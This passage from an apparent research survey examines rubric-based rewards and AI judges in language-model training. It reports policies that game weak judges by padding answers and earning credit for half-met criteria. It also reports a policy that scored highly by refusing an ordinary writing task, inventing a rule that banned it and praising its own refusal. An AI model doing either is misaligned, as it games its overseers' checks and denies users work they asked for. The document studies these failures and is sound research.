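Four experts also scored responses in *Writer-R1* (2026), a project on open-ended creative writing. Training with rubrics raised the average score from 0.546 to 0.708 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The experts used the same criteria and scoring rules as the AI evaluators, so their scores confirm that the writing met those criteria better. This is weaker evidence of improvement than a free choice between two texts.

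*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a method for refining rubrics raised the reward by up to 160% during training, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubrics. This increase is hard to interpret on its own because a policy can raise its reward by exploiting the judge. The gains also carried over to two separate benchmarks, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

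### Policies that satisfy the criteria without improving

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from rubric training is real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

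Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share all three outside graders marked as unmet.

| Training judge | Agreement with the outside graders | Rejected credit, medicine | Rejected credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no rise | 19–28%, no rise |

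With the weak judge, training reward kept rising while the outside graders' scores levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The rubric did not prevent this overoptimisation. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

The most common error, making up 33% of more than 53,000 cases, was giving full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. Judges also credited claims that a response only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

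Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without outside graders. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the outside graders' peak, while the weak judge's reward peaked only near the end. The measure can't reveal faults in the rubric, because the responses used to compute it are written with that rubric in view.

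Those faults were serious. With the rubric, the three leading models preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria rewarded adding material and rarely penalised mistakes. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to things a response should contain and 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way the answer could be misleading or bloated. This explanation fits the growth in length and in false claims, but they didn't test it by changing the rubrics.

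Mahmoud and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the 70% preference for the trained research plans. Several differences could explain this. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words and penalised longer ones, while Mahmoud and colleagues' responses grew much longer. Goel and colleagues also used the version from step 100, because after about step 120 their grader's scores kept rising but scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer rose with them. Their general guidelines penalised flaws that the specific criteria missed. In tests with a smaller policy, Claude judged that 29.7% of criteria were met after training with both, but only 19.8% without the guidelines and 20.9% without the specific criteria. Even so, the experts found the trained plans less feasible, which fits the tendency to add too much. Another difference is that AI judges, not people, preferred the untrained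 medical policy.

Other researchers propose changing the reward to limit padding:

- *Eat Your Precision* (2026) splits a response into parts and measures precision, the share of parts that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage. With equal weights, a response with 90% coverage and 50% precision scores 64%, while one with 80% for both scores 80%.
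- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training, so that the policy can't rely on a fixed list.
- *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses.

### Someone still chooses and weighs the criteria

Choosing what goes into a rubric is still a matter of judgment, even though the rubric makes the standard explicit. If one response is safer and the other more concise, a rubric that lists both qualities can't determine the winner until someone specifies how much each matters. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows that an AI judge can settle such conflicts without saying so and still agree with people often, so high agreement doesn't prove that the rubric determined the result.

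People also differ in how they score each criterion. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* reports that, across 2,707 comparisons from MultiPref, verdicts based on raters' own criterion scores contradicted their choices only 0.6% of the time. Replacing those scores with the average of other raters' scores raised this rate to 28.8%. The criteria therefore explained each rater's choices well, but they didn't give raters a shared standard. This is stronger evidence about people than Cao and colleagues' much smaller human study, in which raters mostly agreed about attributes.

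The choice of criteria can matter more than inconsistency in the judge. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had a model write three separate rubrics for each programming task. The rubrics had almost the same average length and weighting of broad categories, yet a program's score varied about four times as much between rubrics as when the judge reused the same rubric (a standard deviation of 0.081 compared with 0.020). Programming is fairly objective, so the difference could be larger for creative writing.

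The evidence on weighting rubric criteria is mixed. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that with equal weights, several minor criteria can outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria reward the same point more than once. But in one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the labels that marked each criterion's importance raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The judge may have worked out sensible weights for itself, but doing so can also take a judge further from the intended standard. When Cao and colleagues gave a small Qwen judge a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted a dataset's labels, its accuracy improved, but the weights implied by its choices moved further from those that best fitted the labels.

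Some studies report much higher agreement about rubrics. In *PRBench*, a second expert agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, and the experts in the research-plan study rated 84% of the criteria as necessary. For *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed AI judges' rubric scores for 100 writing tasks and agreed with about 90%. But all these experts were reviewing existing criteria or scores. Accepting a reasonable one is easier than arriving at it independently, so these figures probably overstate how far experts share a standard.

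Agreement between people and AI judges also depends on the kind of criterion. In examples from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), they agreed closely on factual criteria but diverged on advice, where the AI judges tended to overlook whether patients could afford a treatment or needed reassurance. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with about 21.5% overall.

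When rubrics make grading reliable, most of the benefit may come from having a known answer, which subjective tasks lack. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges graded the same answers with a full rubric and then with only the official answer. Their agreement was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The result is tentative because only five questions distinguished well between the models being graded, but it is consistent with the large benefit of reference answers on HealthBench.

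### Judges that reason before scoring

Letting a judge reason at length is another way to improve the reward. Earlier evidence was mixed on whether reasoning makes judges of creative writing more accurate. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether greater accuracy leads to a better policy.

They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Some predicted the score directly, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and had the gold judge score the results. In the table, an agreement of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

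| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The second and fourth judges were almost equally accurate but had opposite effects on training. As with Lee and colleagues' reward models, accuracy on a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of the resulting policy's quality. The rubrics, which the gold judge wrote, raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 but didn't prevent the decline.

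The 8B judge agreed more with the gold judge when it reasoned longer. Its agreement was 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. Judges that reasoned longer also generally produced policies with higher gold scores. Longer reasoning takes a lot of computation because the judge has to reason about every response the policy writes. Running the judge used as many processors as training the policy.

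The higher gold scores did not reflect better answers, however. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the Llama policy with the high gold scores produced a refusal, a made-up rule banning the task and a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected. Adding a warning against it to the gold judge's instructions didn't help.

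The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Training with a better judge had only delayed the policy's discovery of a weakness, and stronger models shared that weakness. The gold score rose sharply only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, so a shorter run could have missed the problem.

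Reasoning judges can still be useful. Goel and colleagues had their grader list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it, which made it stricter and brought its scores closer to those of larger models. Human experts confirmed their policy's gain. GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong training judge for Mahmoud and colleagues, whose policy's HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training. But a higher score from another AI judge isn't enough to show that a policy has improved, since the same trick may raise both judges' scores.

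### The remaining role of preferences

Human and AI preferences remain important for tasks where nobody can check the answer. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, wrote in March 2026 that RLHF and RLAIF are still the "predominant training paradigm" for such tasks. This is a claim about the field in general, so it doesn't show how much preference data went into any company's model. The data for their own judges came from a collection that the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, had used for DPO.

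Rubric training also overlaps with preference training. When an AI judge scores responses against the criteria, the method is a form of RLAIF with more detailed instructions. Some methods derive the criteria from preference labels, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that such rubrics can inherit the labels' biases. For example, if people preferred longer answers, a model asked to explain their choices might write a criterion that rewards detail.

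Human preferences are hardest to replace in the final test of a new model. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model to decide when to stop training, but note that a developer of the most capable models would need human experts instead.
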